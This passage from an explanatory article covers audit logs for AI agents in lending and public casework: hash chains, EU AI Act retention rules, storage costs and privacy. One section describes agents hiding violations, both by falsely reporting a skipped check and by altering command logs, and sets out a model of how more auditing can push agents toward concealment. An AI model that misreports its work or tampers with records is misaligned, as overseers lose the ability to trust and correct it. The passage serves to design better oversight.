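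The list should also cover material the agent found itself. Suppose the agent searches the agency's databases, finds twelve records about the woman and puts the three most suspicious in the file. Every statement in the case could be true, but one of the other nine records might confirm her new address. An auditor can find that record only if the log contains the search and all twelve results.

The IRS has told taxpayers since 1964 that their computer systems must let an examiner follow a transaction back to its source. It is reasonable to expect the same of the agency's own AI agent, but the agency's records on other AI projects give some cause for concern. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration looked at five of them and found no testing documents for four, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The IRS accepted the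 criticism and says it has made the recommended changes. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the agency's list of AI projects omitted several tools that contractors were supplying to help build criminal cases, and an auditor can't ask for the records of a tool that isn't on the list. Neither finding concerns the new pilot.

### When an agent has a reason to hide something

If the bank trains an agent to complete as many files as possible, the agent might learn to skip the slow account check and report that it had done it. Unlike misreading a payslip, this would be concealment. If the agent could also write to the log, the auditor would find an entry for a check that never took place.

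AI agents have already tampered with records. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, cite an independent investigation that found some of the agents had developed ways to make a record of computer commands show actions they had not taken.

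The economists Gans and Holden ask when random audits can deter an agent that can hide what it does. In the classic economic theory of law enforcement, people obey a rule if the expected penalty for breaking it is greater than the gain, so audits can be rare if the penalty is large. Gans and Holden find that when the agent can hide violations, more auditing deters some of them, but the agent hides the rest better.

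A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An agent loses 100 points if an audit exposes a violation. Audits expose 50% of the violations the agent doesn't hide and 10% of those it does. Hiding a violation takes effort worth 3 points.

| | Bank audits 5% of cases | Bank audits 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation, including effort | 3.5 points | 4 points |
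| Cheaper option for the agent | Leave it open | Hide it |
| A violation pays if the agent gains | More than 2.5 points | More than 4 points |
| Share of violations the bank finds | 2.5% | 1% |

Doubling the audits deters every violation that would gain the agent between 2.5 and 4 points. The agent still commits the more profitable ones, but now hides them, and the share the bank finds drops from 2.5% to 1%. A manager who looked only at the number of violations found would overestimate how much the agent's behaviour had improved.

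A larger penalty helps only if some evidence survives. With a penalty of 1,000 points and audits of 10% of cases, an agent that hid a violation would lose 13 points on average. But if it could erase all the evidence by giving up 3 points, it would never lose more than 3, however large the penalty. In Gans and Holden's model, rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance which cases the auditor will choose. Otherwise, the developer has to make violations less profitable or concealment harder.

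One way to reduce the agent's incentive to break rules is to give it credit for stopping. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* explains that an agent credited only for finishing may do better by breaking a rule than by reporting that it can't do the task. The bank's agent should therefore get as much credit for passing an unreadable payslip to an officer as for reading a clear one.

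The result is theoretical. Gans and Holden's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it does not measure how often real agents hide violations. A bank that rents a model usually can't set the penalties used in its training, but it can have separate software write the log and store it where the agent has no permission to change or delete entries. This is worth doing even if the agent never tries to deceive anyone, because it also prevents accidental overwriting.

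### A hash chain in three entries

An administrator could edit the log after a complaint, even if the agent can't reach it. A hash chain can reveal such changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly find another text that fits a given code. In a chain, each entry also includes the code of the entry before it.

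The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Code of the previous entry | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading agent: monthly income 2,400 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Recommendation: reject, ratio 43.75% | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Brandt approves the rejection | a94b | 20df |

Suppose someone at the bank changes the income in entry 1 to 2,100 to make the rejection look more justified. The code of entry 1 becomes, say, 5b30, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e. The auditor recalculates the codes and sees that they don't match.

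Someone with control over the whole log could rewrite it and recalculate all three codes, and the new chain would look valid. The bank therefore has to deposit the latest code, 20df, with someone outside its control. A rewritten chain would end in a different code from the one deposited. The deposit also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which checking the chain alone would miss because the remaining entries would still match each other.

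The chain can't show that entry 1 was wrong from the start. The man never earned 2,400 euros a month, but the codes fit the false figure as well as they would the true one. If the system never recorded his upload of a second document, the chain has no gap, because the next entry follows the last one recorded. To find such faults, the auditor still has to compare the log with the payslip and the applicant's list of what he sent.

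Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a similar distinction for grading evidence. An agent's own account gets 0, and a log controlled by the company that provides the agent gets 1. Records that reveal later tampering get 2. To get 3, records must also be protected from fabrication before they are stored, for example by having protected hardware certify which program produced them. Even a grade 3 record would not have helped the man, because it would accurately show that the model wrote 2,400.

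A record can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that downloaded web pages and calculated their hashes. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the content, and 74 of those downloads had stopped at exactly the program's size limit. A hash of half a document is still correct for that half. They suggest that every important record should state whether the reading finished, what its source was and what it excluded. In entry 2 of the loan case, "page 1 of 1" gives some of this information. If it said "page 1 of 2", the auditor would know to look for the other page.

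### Six months of logs and a longer dispute

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features, the article lists what the logs must contain at minimum, including the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for credit scoring, so a bank might comply with a log that omits the payslip text and Brandt's name.

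Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to keep the logs under their control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, such as the bank. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Banks must keep the logs with the documents they hold under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

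After the 2026 postponement, these duties will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Six months may sound generous for a car loan. Under the GDPR, however, a company has one month to answer a request for an explanation and can extend this by two months in complex cases. A data protection authority then has three months to tell the person how a complaint is progressing. If the man is fairly quick and everyone else uses the full time, the dispute could go like this:

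| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | The bank rejects his application |
| 1 April | He asks for an explanation |
| 1 July | The bank answers on the last permitted day |
| 15 July | He complains to the authority |
| 9 September | The six-month minimum ends |
| 15 October | The authority has to report on its progress |

The bank could delete the log five weeks before the authority has to tell him anything. Real disputes often take longer. Van Terheyden, a Cigna patient, had his blood test in autumn 2021 and won his case around June 2022. The EU's highest court ruled on CK's phone contract more than five years after an Austrian court first decided in her favour.

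The minimum period is longer for American lenders, who under Regulation B generally have to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the consumer the outcome. That is still well short of the five years applicants have to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

A sensible bank would keep the records until the deadline for a legal challenge has passed, and suspend deletion as soon as an applicant asks for reasons or complains. The AI Act arguably already supports this, since six months is only a minimum and a log deleted during an ordinary dispute hardly suits the purpose of a lending system. It would be better if the law explicitly required this, because the applicants who most need the log don't know when the bank will delete it.

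### What complete records cost

Storage is probably the smallest expense. If a bank handles 100,000 applications a year and keeps 5.2 megabytes for each, a year's records take up 520 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs about 10 euros a month. Backups and more secure storage might multiply that cost by ten without making it a serious objection.

Long agent runs can take up much more space if the bank stores the full input at every step, because the model usually receives the whole earlier conversation again each time. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100), or 5.05 million tokens. Storing each new piece once and noting which pieces went into each input takes only about 100,000 tokens plus the notes. The auditor can then rebuild any input, provided the notes also record the order of the pieces and any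 text the software cut.

The larger burden is the work. Developers have to pass the case number through every program, capture the reviewer's screen and arrange for suppliers to keep their logs. Someone also has to manage access and answer requests. For a bank that rejects thousands of people, being able to explain a rejection seems worth this work. A small charity that uses an agent to sort requests for used furniture could reasonably keep only the request, the agent's input and output, and the final decision.

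### Privacy and erasure

A complete record of a loan application also contains detailed information about the applicant's private life. For example, some German payslips show whether an employee pays church tax, which reveals something about their religion. This is another reason for the bank to store the payslip separately and put only a reference to it in the log.

The bank could also black out sensitive lines on the payslip, such as the church tax, which reveals the applicant's religion. If it does this before the model reads the payslip, the applicant's religion can't influence the result, and the auditor still has the exact input. If it blacks out only the stored copy, the auditor lacks the exact input and can't test whether the church tax affected the recommendation. It is better to keep the original and restrict access to it than to store an altered copy that looks like the input.

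Records of what Brandt opened and for how long raise a different privacy problem, because a manager could use them to monitor staff. Officers who know they are being timed might open every payslip and leave it on the screen while they do something else, which would make the log less useful to the auditor. The bank should use these entries only to investigate individual decisions and keep them out of performance reviews.

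The GDPR requires companies not to keep personal data longer than necessary. People can often ask a company to erase their data, but it can refuse if, for example, it needs the data for a legal claim or another law requires it to keep them. If the bank no longer needs the payslip but the applicant needs it for a legal claim, he can ask the bank to keep it and restrict its use. He has to ask before the bank deletes it, so the bank should tell him in the rejection letter when it will do so.

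The bank can erase a payslip without breaking the hash chain if the log contains only the payslip's hash. A new entry can record the date and reason for the deletion. But short facts are easy to guess from their hashes, because anyone could hash "monthly income 2,400" and every other likely income until one matched. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each text before hashing it, and deleting the number together with the text.
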